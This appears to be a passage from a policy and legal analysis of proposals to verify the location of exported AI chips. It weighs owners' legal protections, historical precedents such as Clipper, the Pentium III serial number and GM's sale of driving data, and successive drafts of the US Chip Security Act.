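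Nvidia has already used a software licence to restrict hardware that its customers own. In 2017 it changed the terms for its GeForce gaming card drivers to forbid most use in data centres. Buyers could still install their cards in a data centre, but they could not lawfully run Nvidia's driver on them there. Similar terms could require an AI chip's owner to keep a location check running. Recent Nvidia chips also accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which would make the check harder to remove, and US copyright law restricts breaking such locks.

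### Sony's PlayStation 3 update

A firmware update that added location checks would raise a harder question, because it would change a product after the customer had paid for it. In April 2010, Sony issued an update that removed an advertised feature of its PlayStation 3 games console, the ability to install another operating system such as Linux. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network and to newer games. The US Air Force, which was linking more than 1,700 of the consoles into a supercomputer, could leave them on the old firmware because they did not need the network.

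Owners sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2011, accepting that their frustration might be justified but finding no legal basis for holding Sony liable. Sony's licence had warned that updates might remove functions. The Ninth Circuit revived some of the consumer-protection claims in 2014. Sony later settled for $3.75 million, with payments of up to $65 per owner, and no court ever decided whether it had broken the law.

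The surviving claims concerned Sony's advertising, not a general right to keep a device as it was when sold. Data-centre companies would struggle to use even those claims, because consumer law mostly protects individuals. They could protect themselves better by negotiating a contract that let them refuse a monitoring update and still receive security fixes. If Nvidia put both in one release, an owner avoiding location checks would have to run chips with known security flaws.

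### Whether a few messages are a trespass

Common law also protects movable property against interference, through a claim called trespass to chattels. In the leading case on computers, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel employees over nearly two years. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel 4–3. It held that the sender of an unwanted message is liable for trespass to chattels only if the message damages the computer or impairs its working, or threatens to. The time employees lost reading the emails was not harm to Intel's computers.

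Location checks would almost never meet that standard. If a chip spent 10 milliseconds on each of ten checks a day, it would lose about a millionth of its working time. In 2012 a federal court dismissed a similar claim against Apple over location files on iPhones, even though the owners said the files used up storage and battery life.

Heavier mechanisms come closer to giving an owner a legal claim. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program takes 2.9 seconds, so running it every hour would use 0.08% of a chip's time. Across 1,000 chips, that equals losing most of one chip. For comparison, a California court in 2000 ordered a company to stop automated searches that made up about 1.5% of requests to eBay's site, partly because other companies might do the same. An owner would have a clearer case if Shavit's snapshots halted a training run for a day because an outside server had failed.

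The owner's consent would defeat most of these claims, as would a statute requiring the monitoring. Trespass law therefore mainly protects owners against a maker or an outsider who adds monitoring without telling them.

### The EU Data Act

The Data Act gives users rights over data from connected equipment, but not from equipment that mainly handles data for somebody else. Its preamble gives the example of servers that their owners operate entirely for third parties. This covers the servers of a cloud company that rents out all its chips.

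A carmaker in Stuttgart that runs chips for its own design work is probably covered. It could obtain, free of charge, the telemetry that its servers send to their maker. The server maker could use the non-personal data only under a contract with the carmaker, and could not use it to learn about the carmaker's finances or production in ways that harmed the carmaker's commercial position. That restriction addresses the fear that a supplier will use load figures to set prices. A company that uses half its chips and rents out the rest would have to argue about the chips' main function to show that it is covered.

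The Act gives users no general right to switch off data collection, and the maker may ask for broad permissions in its standard contract. However, unfair data terms that one company imposes on another are not binding. The Act also requires cloud companies to take reasonable steps to keep foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when handing it over would conflict with European law. A cloud company in Frankfurt could cite that duty if a US agency demanded its customers' logs.

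### Reporting and disabling

A mechanism that only reports leaves the owner with a working chip, whereas one that disables chips could leave the company in Johor with $25 million of idle equipment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses this difference to defend delay-based checks. It says the owner would control the software, which could not slow or disable a chip even if somebody moved it.

Other proposals combine the two. IAPS suggested that regulators might later remotely lock or throttle chips in restricted places. Burga wants export rules to favour chips that become less useful in restricted regions, for example because the maker has limited how fast they can exchange data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers limiting how many chips an owner can connect. The Chip Security Act would not let BIS require kill switches, but a maker could add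 one voluntarily.

Takings law protects owners less than they might expect if the government disables their chips. In *Loretto* the Court compared two wartime cases. The government had to pay when it seized a coal mine and directed its operation to prevent a strike. It did not have to pay for ordering gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go elsewhere, because it had not occupied or used the mines. Switching off a chip is more like closing the gold mines. In *Horne* the Court also repeated an earlier warning that new regulation may make movable property worthless.

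The Fifth Amendment's separate guarantee of due process offers more protection. The government must usually give owners notice and a hearing before depriving them of property. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down state laws that let officials repossess goods such as a stove and a stereo without a prior hearing. But in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), it made an exception for a yacht on which police had found marijuana, partly because somebody could have sailed it away. The yacht belonged to a leasing company that didn't know about the marijuana. An investment fund that leases out chips could be in the same position, and BIS could argue that a smuggled chip is just as easy to move.

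An automatic shutdown would leave no time for a hearing. If 0.1% of compliant chips failed each monthly check, an owner of 1,000 chips would lose about one a month to false alarms. One shutdown could also force other chips to stop, because chips training a model together constantly exchange results. If a chip only reported problems, its owner could keep using it while an official investigated the alarm and sought the legal authority needed to seize it.

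## Earlier disputes over identifiers and tracking in consumer devices

Owners have sometimes stopped a monitoring function without proving that anyone took their property or searched it unlawfully. In the United States, protests, commercial worries and consumer-protection law have ended several attempts to identify or track people through their devices. However, phones have reported the location of emergency calls for decades, and their owners cannot switch this off.

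### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a microchip that would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators decode them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said the administration wanted to give the public strong encryption without helping drug dealers and terrorists defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency had developed the technology with the Justice Department, the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

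The chip went into a device that attached to an ordinary telephone. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government would split a copy of that key into two parts and store them in separate databases. Every call used a new key, which the chip transmitted in a form that only its secret key could unlock. An investigator with a wiretap order would show it to the custodians of both databases, combine the two parts and decode the call.

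In a toy example, a chip's key is 37, and two custodians hold the numbers 82 and 55. These add up to 137, and the last two digits are the key. Neither custodian can learn anything about the key from their own number, because the other number could be anything from 0 to 99.

The administration called the scheme voluntary and said it gave the police no new authority to listen to calls. People could buy a different product, but they could not use Clipper's encryption without leaving the government able to decrypt their calls. When asked whether it would restrict other strong encryption if Clipper failed, the White House called this a "fundamental policy question" and would not say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

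The government called its arrangement for the Clipper chip "key escrow". The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that in ordinary escrow the parties can see all the terms, and the law sets the custodian's duties. Clipper's users had no such agreement. The White House announced the chip before choosing the custodians, and the two it later picked, NIST and a division of the Treasury, were both part of the executive branch. Splitting the key between them therefore offered less protection than splitting it between independent bodies would have.

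NIST asked for public comments before making Clipper a federal standard. It received responses from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 responses, so they weren't a representative sample. But a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in 1994 also found 80% against the chip.

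Two hundred individual commenters wanted a guarantee that the government would not later ban other encryption, and 193 objected to the Clipper chip's secret algorithm. Twenty pointed out that criminals were unlikely to use the chip. NIST approved the standard anyway in February 1994. It replied that nobody had to use Clipper and that the administration would not propose a law against other encryption. It refused to publish the algorithm because companies could then have built devices that used it without giving the government a key.

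The fear of a ban was reasonable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned against Clipper, later obtained FBI documents through a freedom of information request. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* reports that the bureau believed this kind of encryption had to be compulsory. The FBI was one of the chip's main promoters, though it did not set the administration's policy.

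In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw that let people use the Clipper chip's encryption while keeping investigators out. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, call this the final blow to the proposal, which the EFF considers dead by 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* treats the decisive reason as unknown, but argues that it was the industry's warning about lost sales abroad. Both explanations are plausible. Foreign customers were unlikely to want a phone that the US government could listen to, and the government had less reason to promote the chip once users could keep investigators out.

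The government also used export rules to encourage key escrow. In February 1994 the White House (1994) announced that companies could export products containing the chip to most countries. It later offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they retained the keys. According to Kehl and colleagues, it eventually dropped that condition under pressure from industry and public interest groups, and in September 1999 it lifted nearly all restrictions on retail encryption exports.

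### Whether a location check repeats Clipper

Opponents of monitoring AI chips often cite Clipper. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls it a debacle and argues that any control built into a chip gives attackers a single point of failure. NVIDIA mainly objects to a kill switch that could disable a chip without its owner's consent, and a delay check has no such switch. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper also supports NVIDIA's argument poorly, because it let users evade government surveillance but did not let hackers listen to their calls. A similar flaw in a location check would help smugglers avoid detection.

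The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check could not read anyone's data, would need only a software update, and would run openly under companies' control. Its point about data is the strongest, because anyone who stole Clipper's keys could have decoded private conversations, whereas a landmark operator's records would expose none of the work on the chips.

Another difference is that Clipper depended on a secret algorithm, while a delay check still works if everyone can read the program, because only the device key has to stay secret. The argument about software is weaker, because an owner has the same interest in what a function reveals whether it is built into the chip or added by an update. Sony's PlayStation 3 update showed that a company can change a product after selling it.

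In both the Clipper and chip-location proposals, a government wants private hardware to contain a function that most owners would not choose. Owners would also have to trust that Clipper's custodians would release keys only for lawful wiretaps, or that companies would report a chip's location only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. An owner cannot verify either promise by examining the device.

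AI Frontiers reports that supporters also cite iPhones, which already have location functions and which Apple's customers can disable remotely if they are stolen. NVIDIA rejects the comparison because phone owners choose and control those features. That is a good argument against compulsory checks, but it fits poorly with the report that NVIDIA has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud operators abroad.

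The commercial argument has changed little since the 1990s. Trade groups warn that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive. The Action Fund answers that checks would allow more exports, because without checks the government must either block sales to risky countries or tolerate smuggling. The White House made a similar offer in 1994 when it eased exports of products containing Clipper, but the offer did not persuade the industry. Buyers of encryption soon had foreign alternatives, however, whereas the fund says China cannot yet meet global demand for AI chips.

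A required location check would be more coercive than Clipper in one respect. Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, but an exporter that refused the check might not get a licence.

The comparison with Clipper is therefore weak for a location check that only sends signed, timed replies, but much stronger for a usage log whose firmware can read a customer's memory, because such a log, like Clipper, would give someone a way to access private content. A processor that could only identify itself is a closer precedent for the location check.

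### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each of its new Pentium III processors would carry a unique 96-bit serial number, which any program on the computer could read. Intel added the number to make online purchases more secure and to help companies keep track of their machines, not because any government had asked for it.

Intel told the public about the Pentium III's serial number before the chip went on sale and said it would keep no record of the numbers it saw. Privacy groups worried about what other companies would do with them. Websites already recognised returning visitors with cookies, small files stored on the visitor's computer, but one site's cookie didn't identify the visitor to another site. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) explains that a single number readable by every site would make it much easier to combine records of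 what a person did online. The harm would have come from linking these records, as it would with an AI chip's device key.

Customers could turn off Intel's processor serial number, but it came back on whenever they restarted the computer. On 25 January, three groups, Junkbusters, EPIC and Privacy International, announced a boycott with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Intel gave way the same day and said the number would stay off unless customers turned it on, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). An Intel spokesman told Computerworld that the number should not be on by default for people without technical knowledge.

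The boycott continued, partly because computer makers decided how to configure the machines they sold, so Intel did not fully control the new setting. In CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Jason Catlett of Junkbusters accused Intel of a "sleight of hand", and Intel answered that every maker would have a program for switching the number off. The Independent's *Network* reported that some earlier processors had also left the factory with the same circuit active, though Intel had never meant to offer the number on them.

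The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law. They asked the FTC to halt shipments of the chip and to stop computer makers from selling machines unless the makers had securely disabled the number. Critics argued that a program could bypass Intel's switch and turn the number back on without the customer knowing. Tech Monitor reported that IBM planned to disable the number in the start-up software instead. The FTC never brought a case against Intel.

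In April 2000, news emerged that Intel's next chip would have no serial number. An unnamed Intel source said that the planned security features would not bring enough benefit to outweigh the "bad rep" (McCullagh, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, 2000). Intel officially denied that privacy groups had forced the decision. It told The Register that better technologies were emerging, and a Microsoft spokesman said that Microsoft had never used the number and knew of no software company that had (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000). Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reported that the company would keep the number in its existing Pentium III line.

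These accounts are mostly consistent. Hardly anyone used the serial number, so Intel lost little by abandoning it. The episode is therefore a limited guide to AI chips, because BIS and many legislators want a location check much more than software companies wanted Intel's number. The Register thought the number had never threatened privacy and that Intel had just handled the matter badly.

The serial number also provided poor security. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, pointed out that a website could not verify the number it received, because software on the computer could send a false one. Honest people would lose privacy while criminals evaded the system. An AI chip's signed replies largely solve the problem of false numbers, but not that of linkability.

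Schneier thought the serial number had one good use, tracking stolen processors, which Intel had ruled out. Processors were valuable enough that thieves hijacked trucks to steal them, and a public database of the stolen processors' serial numbers would have destroyed the market for them. A register of diverted AI chips would work the same way only if buyers cared whether their chips had been diverted. A computer shop in 1999 would not have wanted stolen processors, but a buyer of smuggled AI chips usually knows where they came from.

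Intel later added a similar identifying number to its server processors with little public notice, and AMD followed. Only privileged system software can read the number, not ordinary programs or websites. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID added further protection by hiding which device was replying. The public either accepted or never noticed these more restricted identifiers.

### Hidden software on music CDs and rented computers

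Unlike Intel, which announced its plan, the record company Sony BMG did not fully tell customers what its software did. In 2005 it sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers. The on-screen licence mentioned a small program but did not explain that one version would hide itself deep in the operating system. The player also contacted Sony BMG's servers and identified the album a customer was playing.

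Mark Russinovich, a software engineer, found a hidden program that a Sony BMG music CD had installed on his computer, and described it publicly on 31 October 2005. Customers had no easy way to remove the program, and Sony BMG's first removal tool created a new security weakness. Other people's malicious software soon used the program to hide itself. Sony BMG recalled the discs within about two weeks, as states and customers began to sue.

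The FTC settled its own case against Sony BMG in 2007, requiring the company to disclose copy-protection software clearly, obtain consent before installing it and provide a reasonable way to remove it. Customers could exchange their discs and claim up to $150 for damage to their computers. The settlement did not forbid copy protection. For chip owners, the case is mainly a warning about poor engineering, because a function meant to stop copying made customers' machines less secure.

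DesignerWare sold more intrusive software to rent-to-own computer shops, which wanted to recover machines when customers stopped paying. The software could disable a computer remotely and, from 2011, track its location. Its "Detective Mode" could also record keystrokes, capture the screen and take photographs with the computer's camera. A fake registration window tricked some customers into entering their contact details.

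The FTC found that rental shops had installed DesignerWare's software on about 420,000 computers. Most customers knew nothing about it and could not remove it. Some photographs it took showed children or partly undressed people at home. DesignerWare and seven rental companies settled with the FTC in 2012. Aaron's, a national chain whose franchised shops had used the software, settled in 2013.

The settlements banned secret recording but not all tracking. Aaron's could still track a rented computer's location if it gave clear notice and the customer expressly agreed at the time of rental. It also had to notify the customer when it activated tracking, unless it had good reason to believe the computer was stolen and there was a police report. The FTC's charges did not target the function that disabled computers.

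That exception for stolen computers is the part of these cases most like an export check, since both use location to recover or trace missing hardware. But the rental shop owned the computer, while an AI chip usually belongs to the person under suspicion, so a seller or regulator cannot justify tracking it as protecting its own property.

### Fines for speeding in a rental car

American Car Rental, a firm in Connecticut, fitted its cars with satellite trackers around 2000. It charged customers $150 each time they drove faster than 79 miles per hour for at least two minutes. One customer, James Turner, drove to Virginia and found that the firm had taken $450 for three incidents. The rental contract mentioned both the trackers and a fee for speeding, but customers could not turn the trackers off.

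The state's consumer protection commissioner ordered the firm to stop charging the fee and repay its customers, and the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the order in 2005. The firm had argued that the fee covered extra wear on its cars, but the evidence showed that this wear cost about 37 cents per incident. Because the fee was roughly 400 times that amount, the court treated it as an unlawful penalty.

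The dispute was about what the rental firm did with the tracking data, and the court did not rule that a firm may never track its own cars. A chip maker that collected location reports for export enforcement might similarly use them to charge customers who moved chips between countries, even if the contract had disclosed the reports.

### General Motors and the sale of driving data

General Motors (GM) collected location data for OnStar, a service that gives directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash. Many drivers wanted the service, but GM then sold the data for another purpose. When people bought a car, GM encouraged them to join OnStar and Smart Driver, a feature meant to help them assess their driving. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in January 2025 that the enrolment process was so confusing that some drivers did not know they had joined.

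GM recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and for some drivers it collected a precise location every three seconds. It sold the data to companies that compiled reports on drivers, which insurers used to set prices or refuse cover. Drivers who didn't know about GM's Smart Driver program had no reason to look for a way to opt out.

The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver's* (2026) describes how GM sold driving and location data despite stating in its privacy policy that it did not. From 2020 to 2024, GM sold such data on hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, after keeping it for much longer than OnStar needed. GM made about $20 million from such sales nationwide. California's insurance law probably protected drivers there from higher premiums, but drivers in other states had no such protection.

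The FTC finalised its order against GM in January 2026. For five years GM may not disclose location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years it must obtain drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can also request a copy of their data or its deletion, and opt out of most collection. They can turn off precise location if the car has the necessary technology.

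In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million in a settlement, subject to court approval. In October it agreed to pay another $220 million to about three dozen states over the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Moon (2026), in *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million to settle multi-state data privacy*, says 35 attorneys general took part. The two settlements total more than 11 times what GM earned from selling the data, but the larger one amounts to only about $21 per driver.

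The GM case weakens the argument that location data is safe when a company holds it instead of the government. GM had a privacy policy and an internal compliance programme, and neither stopped it from selling the data. A chip maker might be more careful with large corporate customers, though those customers have few other suppliers.

### The location of emergency calls

Mobile phone callers could be anywhere, and emergency operators wanted to find those who could not describe where they were. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that required phone companies to send the caller's number and nearest cell tower to the emergency operator. A later stage, due in 2001, required a position accurate to about 125 metres in two thirds of cases. Companies must now locate most emergency callers to within 50 metres.

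The FCC adopted the rules publicly, after consulting phone companies and emergency services. Phone owners never consented individually, and an iPhone may still send its location during a call to the emergency number even if its owner has turned off location services. The function has survived anyway. It helps the person it locates and normally starts when that person asks for help.

Congress also limited the use of this information. Under the Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999, the location of a customer's call is private, and a phone company generally needs the customer's express prior authorisation to use or disclose it. The law makes exceptions for emergency services responding to a call, close relatives or guardians when somebody faces death or serious injury, and companies that help deliver emergency services.

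These limits did not prevent misuse. The FCC found that the four largest American phone companies had sold access to customers' locations through intermediaries, and a Missouri sheriff had used one such service without proper authority to find people. Motherboard reported in 2019 that some of the data on sale came from the precise satellite positioning meant for emergency calls. In 2024 the FCC fined the companies almost $200 million. They challenged the fines, and federal appeals courts disagreed over whether the FCC could impose them without a jury trial.

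The required tracking function remained in place, but some of the information it made possible reached bounty hunters. The statute at least gave the FCC a clear rule to enforce after the companies broke it. Courts have addressed police access to phone locations as a separate problem, under the Fourth Amendment.

### What separated the accepted from the rejected

The table compares how each function treated the people it affected.

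| Function | What people knew | Off switch | Who could get the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The scheme, but not the algorithm | None for the government's key | Investigators, through two custodians | The government gave it up by 1996 |
| Pentium III number | The number and its stated uses | Yes, but critics doubted it | Any program that asked | Intel left it out of its next chip |
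| Sony BMG software | Little | No easy way to remove it | Sony BMG | Sony BMG recalled the discs |
| Rented computers | Usually nothing | No | Rental shops | The FTC banned spying but allowed location tracking with consent |
| Rental cars | A contract term | No | The rental firm | Connecticut banned the fee |
| GM driving data | A misleading account | Little use to drivers unaware of it | GM, data brokers and insurers | GM must obtain consent and may not sell to reporting agencies for five years |
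| Emergency calls | Public rules | Not for emergency calls | Emergency services | Still required |

Disclosing a technology helped, but it did not guarantee that people would accept it. Sony BMG and the rental shops were easy targets for regulators because they acted in secret, yet Clipper and the Pentium III serial number failed even though their sponsors had announced them. Offering an off switch did not settle the matter either, since Intel provided one and still withdrew its number, while emergency-call location has lasted without one.

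The purpose of the data explains more about how these disputes ended. Regulators often allowed the original function and banned a second use that people had not agreed to. GM can still help drivers after a crash, and Aaron's could still trace a stolen computer. Emergency-call location had a narrow purpose that most people supported, and a statute required the customer's permission for other uses. Clipper also had an official purpose, but its opponents did not believe the government would keep to it.

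People also cared who held the information. They were more willing to give their location to an ambulance service than to an insurer, and many did not trust the government to guard the encryption keys for their calls. Consent counted for more when people could realistically refuse. People who rented computers could not consent to software they had never heard of, and a clause in a car-rental contract did not make an excessive penalty lawful.

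These seven selected cases cannot prove a rule, because the five factors (notice, consent, an off switch, a narrow purpose and a trusted holder) can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the cases cover at most seven. The cases are also well known because people fought over them, so they probably exaggerate how often the public rejects identifiers. Phones and network cards have carried unique numbers for decades with much less protest. All seven cases are American, and commercial reasons may explain the two most famous defeats just as well as privacy concerns do.

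As with emergency-call location, a public law could require an export check and restrict how the results were used, and owners could not switch the check off. But a phone sends its location to get help for its owner, whereas an AI chip would send its location so that somebody could check on the owner. Most honest owners would get little from the check beyond permission to buy the chip. They would therefore have good reason to insist on stricter limits than phone users got, including a ban on commercial use and a short deadline for deleting records, since phone companies sold location data even though the law required their customers' consent.

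## The Chip Security Act and the limits written into it

Congress is close to deciding which of these limits chip owners will get. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. Its sponsors have narrowed it since May 2025, and a June 2026 draft does not call for kill switches, new hardware or checks on chips inside the United States. But it would let the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, record the location and user of every exported AI chip and add requirements later.

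### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. Licence holders would have had to promptly report any credible information they obtained that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have studied "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how smuggled chips function. It would have had to require any such mechanism it found appropriate. The original text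 therefore allowed for both usage logs and remote disabling.

That August, the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) received an amendment that extended the first deadline to a year but kept location verification and the duty to report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports. The committee's version allowed on-site audits as an alternative to location checks.

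In June, Huizenga proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The table compares the Act's original text with the later draft he proposed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Any mechanism Commerce accepts, within a year |
| Reports to BIS | Required, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Optional for Commerce, when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
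| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Altering smuggled chips | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Federal record of location and end user | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who must supply the record | Licence holders | Anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
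| Kill switches, hardware changes and chips in the US | No stated limits | Not called for |

Most of the changes help owners. The federal record is the exception, because Commerce could demand information for it from many more people.

The June draft also makes the main requirement less strict. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June draft changed this to "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself would send to Congress, so Commerce could limit what it had to require by recommending little.

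### Whether Congress has passed it

The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, in July 2026, as the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. The bill probably did not include the Chip Security Act. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 floor amendments, and Huizenga's only entry concerns missile technology. The act was probably not in the underlying bill either, because if it had been, Huizenga would not have needed to propose adding it.

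The act made more progress in the Senate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office on 15 July, reported that the managers of the Senate's defence bill would include the act, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the full House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved, so the two chambers still had a good deal to settle.

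Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, a step Politico called significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a very good chance of becoming law.

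As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, which resembles the later drafts more than the original. The June draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what owners would face, but changing a few words could affect them greatly.

### Audits, certificates and timed replies

The June draft lists three acceptable mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others:

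- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the user is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic certificates from a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware.

The draft uses "attestations" to mean certificates from a company, not signed messages from a chip. They would probably be the least intrusive option, since the company could count its own chips without admitting an inspector or having the chips respond to a landmark server. In return, the company would have to control how the chips were operated, repaired and disposed of.

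This option is mainly for companies with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. Commerce could also accept certificates from other companies it considered reliable, but it would not have to. Suppose an American cloud company opened a data centre near the Malaysian-owned one in Johor. The American company might send Commerce a certificate twice a year, while the Malaysian company answered timing challenges and admitted auditors, even if both used the same chips for the same kinds of customer. Commerce would have a reason to treat them differently, because it can punish an American parent company more easily. But the Malaysian company would lose more privacy because of who owned it, even if it had done nothing suspicious.

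Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and by party. CSET recommended letting companies choose among reliable methods, but the draft leaves the choice to Commerce. An owner who would accept a location check but not an inspection, or the reverse, would have no right to choose between them.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls the delay-based check the toughest option. That may be true for a chip designer, which has to supply the software, but a data centre's customers could easily be worse off with an auditor walking past their machines.

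Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors came. The objection is fair, but surprise inspections would be harder for honest owners to prepare for and would give them less chance to shield customers' equipment.

The requirement would apply when somebody exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Export law counts a change of user inside one country as a transfer. If the company in Johor had bought its chips before the rule took effect, it could probably keep running them without a new mechanism. Selling them to a company in Penang might trigger the requirement, which could make older chips harder to resell.

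### What the limits exclude

The June draft would not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a device from working outside a set area. It also would not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware or meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. The cybersecurity limit partly addresses the objection that a required check could add a vulnerability, but the draft does not specify who would decide whether a weakness was meaningful.

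The law would also exclude ordinary central processors, most network switches, and products that their makers did not design or market for data centres, which should leave out a gaming card in somebody's home. Coverage would depend on how a product was designed or marketed, not on how its owner uses it, so a single H100 that a foreign university bought for medical research would still be covered. The law would not cover chips inside the United States, so an American university would not have to answer checks on its own campus, but a server it shipped to a partner in Kenya would be covered.

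The exclusions for central processors, network switches and products not meant for data centres are fairly firm, because the draft writes them into its definition of the products it covers. The limits on kill switches, hardware changes, weakened cybersecurity and chips inside the United States are weaker than they look. They follow the words "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", which do not forbid the Secretary of Commerce from doing any of the things listed. The Secretary could argue that the law left existing powers untouched, including the power to attach conditions to export licences, and the draft separately preserves the department's other enforcement authority. A court might still reject a kill switch that Commerce tried to require under this act, because Congress had explicitly said the act didn't call for one. Owners would be safer if the text read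 "authorize" instead of "direct".

The bill's limits apply to the government and leave chipmakers free to do more monitoring. According to Faisal, Nvidia is requiring cloud operators abroad to run Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits. Those operators may therefore have to accept detailed telemetry under Nvidia's terms, although the bill would require much less.

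Under the draft, Commerce would have to explain how its rules would work in countries that protect personal data or require companies to store data locally, and be flexible where those laws need a different approach. This would help a European hospital or cloud company that might otherwise have to break one country's law to obey another's. Commerce might, for example, let it use an audit instead of a network check. But Commerce would not have to grant an exemption, and most privacy laws protect people rather than companies.

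### The federal record

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund offered an assurance that location data would stay with companies unless something looked wrong. This fairly describes the reporting duty in the original bill, but it leaves out another power in both versions.

Without any sign of wrongdoing, Commerce could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad and "maintain a record" that included each chip's location and current end user. If all 1,000 chips in Johor passed every check for a year, the government would receive no reports about them under the reporting duty, but Commerce's record could still list all of them.

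The power is optional, so Commerce might never build a full record. BIS can already demand business records from companies under export law, but those demands usually concern a particular company or shipment, while this record could cover every chip all the time. If updated regularly, it would show how fast each foreign cloud company was growing and where it had moved its equipment.

The June draft does not say how precise a location must be. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the chip measures, told the Senate hearing on 3 December that exported chips should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Recording only the country would meet that aim and reveal little about an owner's business, but the draft would also allow records of street addresses, which would reveal much more.

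The draft does not define "end user" either. If the term means the company that runs the machines, the record would list the company in Johor. If Commerce read it to include customers who rent the machines, the record would also list the hospitals. Rules against remote use by Chinese companies would give officials a reason to prefer the broader reading.

The June draft would give owners some protection by extending the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act to the new scheme. That section keeps licence applications and related information from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. It mainly prevents publication and would not stop other uses within the government. The draft sets no date for deleting old locations, does not ban secondary uses, and gives owners no right to see or correct their entries. It would also extend the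 Act's exemption from ordinary administrative procedure to the new rules, though it requires Commerce to consult the public.

### When a failed check becomes a report

The original bill required licence holders to report suspected diversion, and the August 2025 amendment kept a notification duty. Under the June 2026 draft, Commerce must issue a final rule that "may include a reporting requirement", so companies would have to report only if Commerce chose to require it.

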